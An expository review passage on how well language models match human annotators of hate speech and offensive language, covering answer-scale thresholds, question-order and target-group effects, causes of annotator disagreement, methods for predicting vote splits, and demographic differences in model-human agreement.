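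The choice of question can therefore determine whether a model looks too strict or too lenient. Models tend to flag too much when researchers ask only "Is this hate speech?", but the same models may flag too little when researchers ask only "Does this dehumanise the group?" Raising the cut-off would reduce over-flagging on the first question but worsen under-flagging on the second.

### Agreement on an answer scale that doesn't work

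The τ terms show whether the answer options work as a scale. Each step should be higher than the one before, so it takes a worse comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". If the steps are out of order, some middle options are never the most likely answer, however mild or severe the comment.

For a question with three answers and a comment for which θ − δ − α = 0, swapping the two step heights gives very different answers.

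| Steps | "Disagree" | "Unsure" | "Agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order (τ₁ = −1, τ₂ = 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Out of order (τ₁ = 1, τ₂ = −1) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, raters jump from one end to the other and mostly skip the middle.

For sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack or defence, the models' steps were in the right order. Insult and status each had one step out of place. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps followed no overall order, so a model's "agree" didn't reliably indicate a milder comment than its "strongly agree".

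This did not show up in the usual agreement statistics. On the violence question, alpha among the nine models was 0.76, higher than the 0.70 among people. Alpha measures whether raters give the same answers, so it can be high even when they all misuse the scale in the same way. If nine models read ten comments and all answered "strongly agree" to the same two and "strongly disagree" to the other eight, alpha would be a perfect 1, even though the models would have used the five-point scale only to answer yes or no, without distinguishing degrees of violence.

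People's answers to the genocide question had the same fault as the models' answers, and the human scale now treats dehumanisation, violence, genocide and status as questions with two answers. Researchers who use models can fix their data the same way, by merging neighbouring options until the steps are in order. They lose little information, because the extra options weren't measuring anything.

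### Question order and target group

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the first eight questions, so that the models answered about genocide before insults or sentiment. Most models then rated the content as less hateful overall, possibly because an ordinary insult seems mild after a question about mass killing.

The shift was significant only for the four least capable models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). It was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers fell by a factor of 1.84. At those odds, an answer it had given half the time would drop to about 35 per cent. For MiniMax M2.5 the factor was 1.31, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 43 per cent.

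Asking the questions one at a time avoids order effects, and it changed the threshold by less than 0.2 for most models. The exception was MiniMax M2.5, whose threshold dropped by 0.63. Researchers using one of the weaker models would do well to try asking the questions both separately and together.

Thresholds also depended on whom a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol used the larger set of 5,990 comments to estimate a separate correction for each pairing of the nine models with the 14 target groups. Of these 126 corrections, 82 were significant. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments that targeted Muslims than for comments in general, and most had lower ones for comments that targeted Jewish people. Thresholds were generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, they were higher among the more capable models and lower among the rest. Thresholds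 varied the most from group to group for Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1.

The count of 82 shows that such effects are common, but they may be small, because with so many comments even small differences can be statistically significant. They matter most when researchers compare groups. Someone using one of these models to study a forum would find more hostility against Muslims, relative to gay people, than human raters would. Raising or lowering a single cut-off wouldn't correct this.

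Sachdeva and Boudol took each comment's severity from the human answers, so a correction measures only how a model differs from those people, and it is harder to tell which of them is biased. If the 2019 annotators were too forgiving of attacks on Muslims, a model that judged such attacks fairly would appear to have too low a threshold. People's judgements do vary with the target. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) found widespread biases among human annotators, and different ones in models told to answer as particular kinds of people.

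All these estimates come from one corpus, which is mostly in English. Each model labelled each comment only once, so some of the differences between individual answers are random. This randomness affects the thresholds and the corrections for each question, which are based on 70 comments, more than the estimates for the target groups, which are based on thousands.

### Why some answers came out backwards

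*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026), another study of the same corpus, seems to contradict these results. It compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with the human annotators. The models' answers correlated strongly with people's on insult, humiliation and attack or defence, but were "systematically inverted" on respect, sentiment and hate speech. Taken literally, this means that the models rated the most hateful comments as the most respectful.

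Jradi and colleagues describe this as a split between explicit behaviour, which models recognise, and evaluation, which they get backwards. But the two sets of questions also differ in the order of their answers, which the questionnaire lists from harmless to hateful for some questions and from hateful to harmless for others. The table shows the order in which Sachdeva and Boudol reproduce the answers, along with the average kappa between their nine models and the median human answer. This version of kappa gives partial credit when the two answers are close.

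| Question | First answer listed | Jradi and colleagues | Kappa in Sachdeva and Boudol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Strongly disagree (harmless) | Matched people | 0.87 |
| Humiliation | Strongly disagree (harmless) | Matched people | 0.76 |
| Attack or defence | Strongly defending (harmless) | Matched people | 0.82 |
| Respect | Strongly disrespectful (hateful) | Inverted | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | Strongly negative (hateful) | Inverted | 0.90 |
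| Hate speech | Yes (hateful) | Inverted | 0.70 |

The answers to the three inverted questions start at the hateful end. In the corpus, a higher number means a more hateful answer to every question, so "respect" measures disrespect. Kennedy and colleagues found that all ten questions correlated positively, with a correlation of 0.89 between respect and insult. That correlation would be negative if a high number meant a respectful comment.

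Suppose a researcher numbers a model's answers from 0 to 4 in the order listed. A comment that both the model and the annotators call strongly disrespectful is then scored 0 for the model and 4 for the annotators. If they choose the same answer for every comment, the correlation for respect will be −1.

Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the numbering where necessary, and their models showed no inversion. Respect had the highest kappa of all ten questions. An inverted model would have had a kappa below zero, so even one among the nine would have kept the average below 8/9, or 0.89. The averages for respect and sentiment were both higher than that, so no model was inverted on either question. This includes Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the Llama models that Jradi and colleagues tested.

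The direction of the numbering is therefore the most likely explanation. The models could really have respect and sentiment backwards, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are older, but it would be strange for two companies' models, in two sizes each, to make the same mistake while judging insults correctly. The question about status would make a good test, since its answers also start at the hateful end ("strongly inferior"). A quicker check is to read the models' answers to a few plainly hateful comments before converting those answers to numbers.

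The inversion makes little difference to the study's most useful result. Jradi and colleagues used a regression to predict the corpus's severity score from the models' answers to the separate questions. A regression can give a question a negative weight, so an inverted answer is as informative as a correct one. The best version explained 71 per cent of the variation in the human scores and did better than asking a model for a score directly. The 71 per cent is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.84, roughly what Kennedy and colleagues achieved with a classifier trained on the text of the comments.

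*xList-Hate* (2026) similarly replaces the single question "Is this hateful?" with a checklist of diagnostic questions, so moderators can see which answers led to a decision. But the regression still needs comments with human severity scores to learn how much weight to give each answer.

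## Posts on which people disagree

A Rasch model attributes much of the disagreement between raters to their different thresholds. But people also disagree about a post because one of them misread it, or because it can be read in two ways. Whether a language model should be expected to match the majority on such a post depends on why people disagreed.

### Why people disagree

Researchers use different names for the causes of disagreement, but most lists include the four below. The examples are invented, except for the reclaimed slur, which comes from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026).

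| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired annotator skims "I don't think refugees are scum" and marks it hateful | Ask the annotator again |
| Unclear text | A post contains a slur that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and nothing shows who wrote it | Give annotators more context |
| Vague category | The instructions don't say whether swearing in "bloody good match" counts as offensive | Write clearer instructions |
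| Differing values | One annotator finds a joke about the Pope funny and another finds it offensive | Record both answers |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, recommends clearer instructions both when annotators' values differ and when categories are vague. That suits a platform that wants annotators to apply its rule. But if researchers want to know how people react to a post, instructions that dictate the answer will hide those reactions.

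The causes of disagreement can be hard to separate. When context is missing, raters make different guesses about it, according to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023). A rater's guess about who wrote a post may well depend on the rater's own politics, so disagreement over an unclear text can also reflect a difference in values.

Differing values seem to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Sandri and colleagues found subjectivity to be a more common cause than sloppy labelling, ambiguity or missing information. People also disagree more about the posts that moderators care about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the average disagreement score was 0.50 for posts that the majority called hateful and 0.13 for the rest.

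Some disagreements disappear when annotators discuss them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed each other's answers and explained why they differed. At first, their answers were identical for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining cases were differences of interpretation, and annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid. Many of these annotators would probably have given the same set of answers if the form had allowed more than one.

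### Asking the same person twice

A dataset doesn't show whether an annotator who disagreed with the others made a mistake or meant their answer. To find out, researchers can show the annotator the same post again later. If the answer was a mistake, the annotator will probably change it, and otherwise they will probably repeat it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks for subjective questions, on which annotators aren't expected to agree with one another but each should give the same answer twice.

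Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, turned this idea into a scoring method. They define a person's "primary label" as the one that person would choose most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Suppose a person departs from their primary label with probability *p*. Two answers to a yes-or-no question then differ only if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is

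*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

The researchers applied this to a version of Civil Comments that Jigsaw released for a competition. It contained 100,696 repeat labels, but few people had labelled the same comment more than twice, so the researchers pooled comments with similar votes. On comments that just under 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time, which makes *p* about 0.18.

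If six people call a comment toxic and four do not, and *p* is 0.18, Gordon and colleagues estimate that 54 per cent of the labels are settled "toxic" opinions, 28 per cent are settled "not toxic" opinions and 18 per cent are slips. Leaving out the slips changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, but more than a third of people still disagree with the majority.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary program that always gives the majority's answer. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a toxic comment is rated more toxic than a non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 1 against majority labels, by definition, but only 0.73 against individual people's primary labels. Without the correction for slips it scored 0.70, so slips explained little of the shortfall. A real classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against individuals. At picking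 the right meaning of a word in a sentence, the imaginary program was still 99.7 per cent accurate, because hardly anyone disagreed.

The correction removes only part of the effect of slips. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, so each person's usual answer was known. Their estimate of the rate of slips was 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent they observed. But the correction closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and on usual answers, and about a third of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC. Even a correction three times as large would raise the program's score on the full dataset only from 0.70 to 0.81.

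Annotators who give a post the same label twice may have misunderstood the instructions and misapplied them both times. Those who change their label haven't necessarily made a mistake. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person may notice different parts of a text on each reading and be willing to accept either decision. Researchers also can't tell from repeat labelling whether people disagree because a category is vague or because their values differ, since people may answer consistently in both cases. To find out, they have to ask annotators for their reasons.

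### Twelve models and 10,753 tweets

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on disputed posts. It used MD-Agreement, a set of 10,753 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election. Five trained annotators had labelled each tweet offensive or not, and 58 per cent of the tweets had at least one dissenting vote.

Few of those votes were plain mistakes. Sandri and colleagues reviewed 2,570 of the disputed tweets and found labelling errors in only 12. In Civil Comments, Gordon and colleagues estimated that about one label in eight was not the person's usual answer. The two figures measure different things, because a reviewer looks for labels that nobody could defend, while repeat labelling also catches defensible labels that the same person wouldn't give again.

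The table shows how often GPT-4o, the most accurate of the twelve models, matched the majority. The column for one of the five annotators is calculated from the votes alone. On a 4–1 split, for instance, four of the five annotators match the majority.

| Votes | Tweets | One of the five annotators | GPT-4o | Average of 12 models | Always "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,535 | 100% | 94.0% | 87.2% | 80.9% |
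| 4–1 | 3,156 | 80% | 80.7% | 70.6% | 64.7% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 60% | 59.9% | 56.9% | 54.6% |

Models matched the majority less often on disputed tweets, but the annotators' own scores fell just as steeply. This casts doubt on Lu, Ma and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with ambiguous cases because they miss nuances that people would catch. GPT-4o matched the majority on disputed tweets about as often as a member of the panel did. The average model was 13 points behind the annotators on unanimous tweets and only 3 points behind on 3–2 splits, so it fell furthest short of people on the tweets they found easy. BERT showed the same pattern on HateXplain, where many of the disputes were over whether a post was hateful or only offensive.

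When five people split 3–2 on a tweet, a sixth would probably match the majority less than 60 per cent of the time, because the sixth person's vote didn't help to form it. Accuracy on these tweets is also a poor measure of a model's quality. A program that called every tweet inoffensive would score only 5 points below GPT-4o.

### Which models lean towards "offensive"

When annotators voted three to two that a tweet was inoffensive, the models called it offensive 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40 per cent for the annotators themselves. The models therefore leaned towards "offensive". The prompt may have contributed, because its definition included profanity and vulgar expressions.

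The models differed greatly in how often they flagged these tweets as offensive. GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 39 per cent of the tweets that the panel narrowly judged inoffensive and 59 per cent of those it narrowly judged offensive, almost exactly matching the panel's own rates of 40 and 60 per cent. For Gemini 1.5, the figures were about 77 and 91 per cent. F1 hides this kind of over-flagging. On 3–2 splits, the twelve models averaged an F1 of 0.63, but flagging every tweet would have scored 0.62.

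Different thresholds also explain why some models disagreed with each other. Lu, Ma and colleagues compared six models on tweets with 3–2 splits and found the lowest agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with a kappa of 0.28. But GPT-4o flagged about 48 per cent of these tweets and Gemini about 83 per cent. The highest kappa possible at those rates is 0.32, so Gemini must have flagged nearly every tweet that GPT-4o did.

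### Certainty about a split vote

A model that matches the majority as often as people do can still be overconfident. Lu, Ma and colleagues ran eleven of the models five times each at different settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. They used the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence that a tweet was offensive. Even on tweets that split people 3–2, agreement between a model's runs had a kappa above 0.75.

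The researchers compared this confidence with the human soft label by squaring the difference between the two. For a tweet with a soft label of 0.6, a model that labels it "offensive" every time has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and one that labels it "not offensive" every time has an error of (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. A model that is split evenly between the two labels has a smaller error than either, (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

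The table gives the average squared error for GPT-4o and four comparisons, three of them calculated from the votes. Lower is better.

| | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five annotators | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.114 |
| Average of 11 models | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.176 |
| 50% for every tweet | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
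| 34% for every tweet | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.109 |

The last row shows a program that ignores the text and always answers 34 per cent, the average share of "offensive" votes in the dataset. It has a lower overall error than any of the models. This supports the finding of overconfidence, because the models' near-certain answers on split votes added more error than their use of the text removed. It also shows that squared error is a poor measure on its own, since the program gives the same answer for a harmless tweet as for a vicious one.

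GPT-4o's overall error is almost the same as that of a single annotator, whose one vote is also all or nothing. Casting such a vote doesn't make an annotator overconfident, but all-or-nothing answers become a problem when a model replaces the whole panel. A platform that sent only the model's uncertain cases to human moderators would miss many of the posts on which people disagree.

### Scoring the spread of votes

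Statisticians call the average squared error of a set of probabilities the Brier score. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used it together with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. If *P* is the distribution of human votes, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*).

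The sum runs over the possible answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For a post that 60 per cent of people call intolerant, the two measures give the following scores.

| Model's answers | Brier score | JSD |
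|---|---|---|
| "Intolerant" every time | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| "Not intolerant" every time | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| "Intolerant" half the time | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For yes-or-no questions, the two measures usually rank models in the same order. JSD is more useful with three or more categories because it compares the whole distribution.

Ruiz and colleagues used 300 German TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, all of which the platform had removed. People had answered five questions about each post. They agreed fairly well on whether it was political (alpha 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but less on whether it was intolerant (0.48), meant to amuse (0.55) or encouraged reflection (0.38). The researchers scored models against majority labels on the first two questions and against the spread of votes on the other three. They tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's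 Qwen 2.5 VL, which can process video frames as well as text, and ran each model five times. The table shows Brier scores for the three disputed questions.

| Question | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerant | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Meant to amuse | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Encourages reflection | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

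The mid-sized model was closest to the human votes on intolerance in both families. Ruiz and colleagues conclude more broadly that mid-sized models often capture the spread of human judgements better than the largest ones. They report that the mid-sized Gemma matched or beat the largest in five of six cases, but these cases are three questions, each scored in two ways that nearly always agree. The largest Qwen did best on both entertainment questions.

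A model that answered 50 per cent for every post could never score worse than 0.25, because no share of votes is more than 0.5 away from one half. The largest Gemma model did worse than that on intolerance and amusement. The mid-sized models may also have scored well on intolerance simply because they said "yes" less often. If few people called most of the posts intolerant, a model that rarely said "yes" would score well without recognising which posts were disputed. Qwen 7B did miss more of the posts that people agreed were political, 28 per cent compared with 5 per cent for Qwen 72B.

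### Asking a model to predict the split

Repeated yes-or-no answers may not fairly measure how well a model can predict disagreement. A model that estimates that 60 per cent of people would find a tweet offensive could still answer "yes" every time, since "yes" is the likelier answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this method with asking models directly what percentage of annotators would say "yes". The direct question gave predictions closer to the human votes in 92.5 per cent of 120 comparisons on random samples, and in 98.3 per cent on posts where people were deeply split. Some of the overconfidence that Lu, Ma and colleagues found may therefore come from how they measured it.

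Ni and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and actual share of "yes" votes. They also tested whether the model predicted the most disagreement on the posts where people disagreed most, by correlating the predicted and actual values of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" votes. This quantity is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. A program that predicts the same share for every post can have a low average distance, but its predictions don't vary, so they can't correlate with the actual values.

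Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning models predict disagreement better than ordinary models. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length, mostly by practising on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. The researchers compared DeepSeek's R1 models with ordinary models built from the same base models, across five datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. When people were deeply split on an item, the reasoning models came closer to the human votes in only 18 per cent of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ordinary models did better when asked to reason step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

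Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer is the cause. They read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary model gave different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's response discussed how people from different backgrounds might react.

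The results for hate speech are less clear. On a random sample of posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, reasoning models missed the human votes by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 to 23 for ordinary models. On deeply split posts, reasoning models missed by 22 points, compared with 21 for ordinary models that reasoned step by step and 23 for those that didn't. A program that always answered 50 per cent would have done better on the split posts, missing by at most 17 points, because the researchers had selected posts on which the minority was at least a third of the annotators.

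### Training on the votes

Researchers trained classifiers to predict disagreement before they tried it with large language models. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes several approaches. One is to train on soft labels, and another is to predict each annotator's answer separately and use the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty. When Muhumuza and colleagues tried both on HateXplain, accuracy stayed much lower on disputed posts than on unanimous ones, but a method can predict the spread of votes better without raising accuracy.

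Human votes are still valuable for this purpose. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on thousands of vote shares. It missed the human votes on the random Gab sample by 12 points, compared with 14 for the best large model. Its correlation with human disagreement was higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.46. On deeply split Gab posts, however, the large models came closer.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two eight-billion-parameter language models to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. In the first stage, the models learned mainly from the labels of tweets on which people agreed, and from explanations of why other tweets were disputed. GPT-4o wrote these explanations after being given the human votes. In the second stage, the models generated their own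 answers and received a higher reward the closer their confidence was to the human votes.

The table shows Qwen 3's results on 3,057 tweets from MD-Agreement that the researchers kept out of training. The figures for a single annotator are calculated from the votes.

| Training | Matches the majority | Average distance from the share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27 points |
| Majority labels only | 82% | 20 points |
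| Majority labels, explanations and confidence | 80% | 17 points |
| Full method | 84% | 16 points |
| One of the five annotators | 83% | 23 points |

Training on majority labels alone brought the model closer to the votes, mostly because the model was right more often, but this training also pushed many answers towards 0 or 100 per cent. About two-thirds of the further improvement came from including explanations and confidence in the training, and the rest came from the more elaborate parts of the method. The results for Llama 3.1 were similar. These small models came closer to the spread of votes than a single annotator could with one yes-or-no answer, without losing accuracy.

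The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. Lu, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen 3 on sarcasm or emotion and then tested it on the same tweets. Its predictions differed from the votes by 23 or 24 points, compared with 27 for the untrained model and 16 for the one trained on tweets about offence. A developer who wants a model to predict how people will split over offensive posts still needs several people's votes on such posts.

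Some disagreement can't be predicted from the text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict how widely people's ratings of a post would vary. They used three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, including Kennedy and colleagues' corpus. Predicted and actual variance had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45. The correlation could not have reached 1 because most posts had about four or five ratings, which give only a rough estimate of how much people in general would disagree.

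Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how far people split into opposite camps, with an index that uses the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

index = 2 × min(*P*_low, *P*_high) × (1 − *P*_mid).

The disagreement index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 when either end is empty. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three people rated it not offensive and three rated it offensive, so its index is 1. For posts near that maximum, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such posts were rare in the training data, and a few careless ratings can make a post look more divisive than it is. The split may also depend on who rated the post, which a model cannot infer from the text alone.

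## Whose judgement counts as the human one

People disagree about whether a post is offensive or hateful, partly because of who they are and what instructions they have. A researcher testing a model therefore has to decide whose judgement it should match. This could be the average view of a population, the view of a particular group, such as the people a post attacks, or the result of applying a written policy.

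Suppose 100 people, ten of them Polish, read the invented post "Typical Polish plumber: late, drunk and wants cash". Nine of the ten Polish readers find it hateful, and so do 27 of the other 90.

| What the model should match | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Majority of all readers (36% say "hateful") | Not hateful |
| Majority of Polish readers (90% say "hateful") | Hateful |
| A policy against insulting generalisations about a nationality | Hateful |
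| A policy against slurs and threats only | Not hateful |

A model that answers "not hateful" is right by two of these standards and wrong by the other two.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. In "descriptive" annotation, they give their own opinions, while in "prescriptive" annotation, they apply a rule whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement in descriptive annotation shows that people's opinions differ, whereas in prescriptive annotation it means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

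Neither approach is better in general, but a dataset should follow one of them. A moderation team needs labels that follow its policy, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends the rule-based approach for that purpose. Many datasets fall between the two. Röttger and colleagues couldn't classify Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset as either type, because its instructions included a definition but left annotators to judge matters such as the writer's intent.

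To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 crowd-workers in Britain into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. The original annotators had split two to one on each of these tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, given in one sentence | 73% | 0.15 |
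| Apply the criteria for hate speech, given in detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the one-sentence definition disagreed as much as those giving their opinions, and on much the same posts. Labels collected with a short definition may therefore be opinions, even if the dataset's creators meant them as applications of a rule. Brief instructions may also partly explain the low agreement among people in many hate speech datasets. On these tweets, a model with a kappa of 0.5 would look better than a person by the first standard and clearly worse by the third.

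A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the guidelines were good. Anyone can at least read the guidelines, though, so a person who objects to a label can see which rule produced it.

### Which annotators models agree with

If the aim is to match people's opinions, it matters whether models match some groups better than others. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, using 219,359 annotations from five English datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar, a smaller open model, the same questions the annotators had answered.

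The models' ratings correlated with the average human rating at between 0.24 (Solar on one dataset) and 0.85 (Gemini on another). The researchers also compared each annotator with the average of the others. Models did better than the typical annotator on three datasets and about as well on the other two. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were compared with the average of all the annotators, which is less noisy than an average that leaves one out.

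The table gives GPT-4o mini's correlations with everyone's average rating and with the averages for White and Black annotators.

| Dataset | Everyone | White annotators | Black annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| NLPositionality | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

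All three models correlated less with Black annotators than with White annotators on all five datasets. No other difference was as consistent. For example, the models were closer to women than to men on four datasets, but closer to men on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because there were far fewer Black annotators. In POPQUORN, a typical comment had about six ratings from White annotators and one or two from Black annotators. So few ratings would lower the correlation with Black annotators even if the model suited both groups equally well. If we treat POPQUORN's low agreement (alpha 0.29) as the reliability of one rating, we would expect a model that correlates at 0.67 with the average of six people's ratings to correlate at only 0.43 with one person's rating, or 0.53 with the average of two. By this rough estimate, having so few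 ratings from Black annotators accounts for more than half of the gap in POPQUORN.

The small number of Black annotators probably doesn't account for all of the gap. Asian annotators were even scarcer in POPQUORN, yet GPT-4o mini's correlation with them was higher, at 0.48. There was also a gap in Annotators with Attitudes, where a third of the annotators were Black.

Alipour and colleagues then used regressions to predict whether a model would give exactly the same label as an individual annotator, which avoids noisy averages. For GPT-4o mini, annotators' gender and ethnicity, together with the dataset, explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when the regression also included the label, how difficult the post was, how readily the annotator called posts offensive, and how much the annotator agreed with others of the same gender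 and ethnicity.

"Difficulty" here means how widely annotators' answers varied, so part of its effect on agreement is arithmetic. When five people give five different ratings, a model can match at most one of them. Even so, knowing who an annotator was helped little in predicting whether a model would agree with them. After these adjustments, GPT-4o mini's odds of matching a Black annotator were 11 per cent lower than for a White one. If it matched White annotators 60 per cent of the time, it would match Black annotators about 57 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

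### Why studies point to different groups

Earlier studies disagreed about which groups models match best. Several used POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) created for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* to study annotators' backgrounds. They recruited 262 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and race, to rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators on average, and people over 60 also gave higher ratings. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

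*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. When rating how polite emails were, models were also closer to women than to men, but for offensiveness, all but one of the models were about equally close to both. Alipour and colleagues cite the closer match with women as conflicting with *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which used the same dataset and found no such match. The offensiveness results mean the two studies conflict less than that suggests. They also used slightly different ratings, since the 2024 study sampled three per comment.

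Another study, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), had 484 volunteers judge whether 300 posts were hate speech. GPT-4's correlation was 0.39 with Asian and Asian American volunteers and 0.38 with White ones, so its apparent closeness to the first group is far too small a difference to mean anything. When Alipour and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on these data, its correlations with the two groups were again almost identical (0.65 and 0.66). Some of GPT-4's highest correlations came from very few ratings, such as 0.75 with people living in Baltic countries, who supplied only 14.

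Unlike Alipour and colleagues, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks, with three prompts for each. The favoured group changed with the dataset. Models agreed more with White annotators on POPQUORN but more with non-White annotators on NLPositionality. All the differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the annotators was again the best predictor of whether models agreed with them.

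The two studies got opposite results on NLPositionality, although each used 299 of its 300 posts. Alipour and colleagues used labels from 412 people, and Brown and colleagues used labels from 1,082. Brown and colleagues put everyone who wasn't White into one group, which can hide a gap that affects only Black annotators. They also asked the models about toxicity, while the volunteers had judged hate speech. Brown and colleagues counted exact matches, which depend on thresholds as well as ranking, while Alipour and colleagues compared groups using correlations.

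In Alipour and colleagues' results, whether the models agree more with Black or White annotators depends on the measure. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on two of the datasets, and both models' ratings correlated less with Black annotators' ratings than with White annotators'. But before adjusting for difficulty and the other factors, both models were more likely to match a Black annotator's rating exactly than a White one's.

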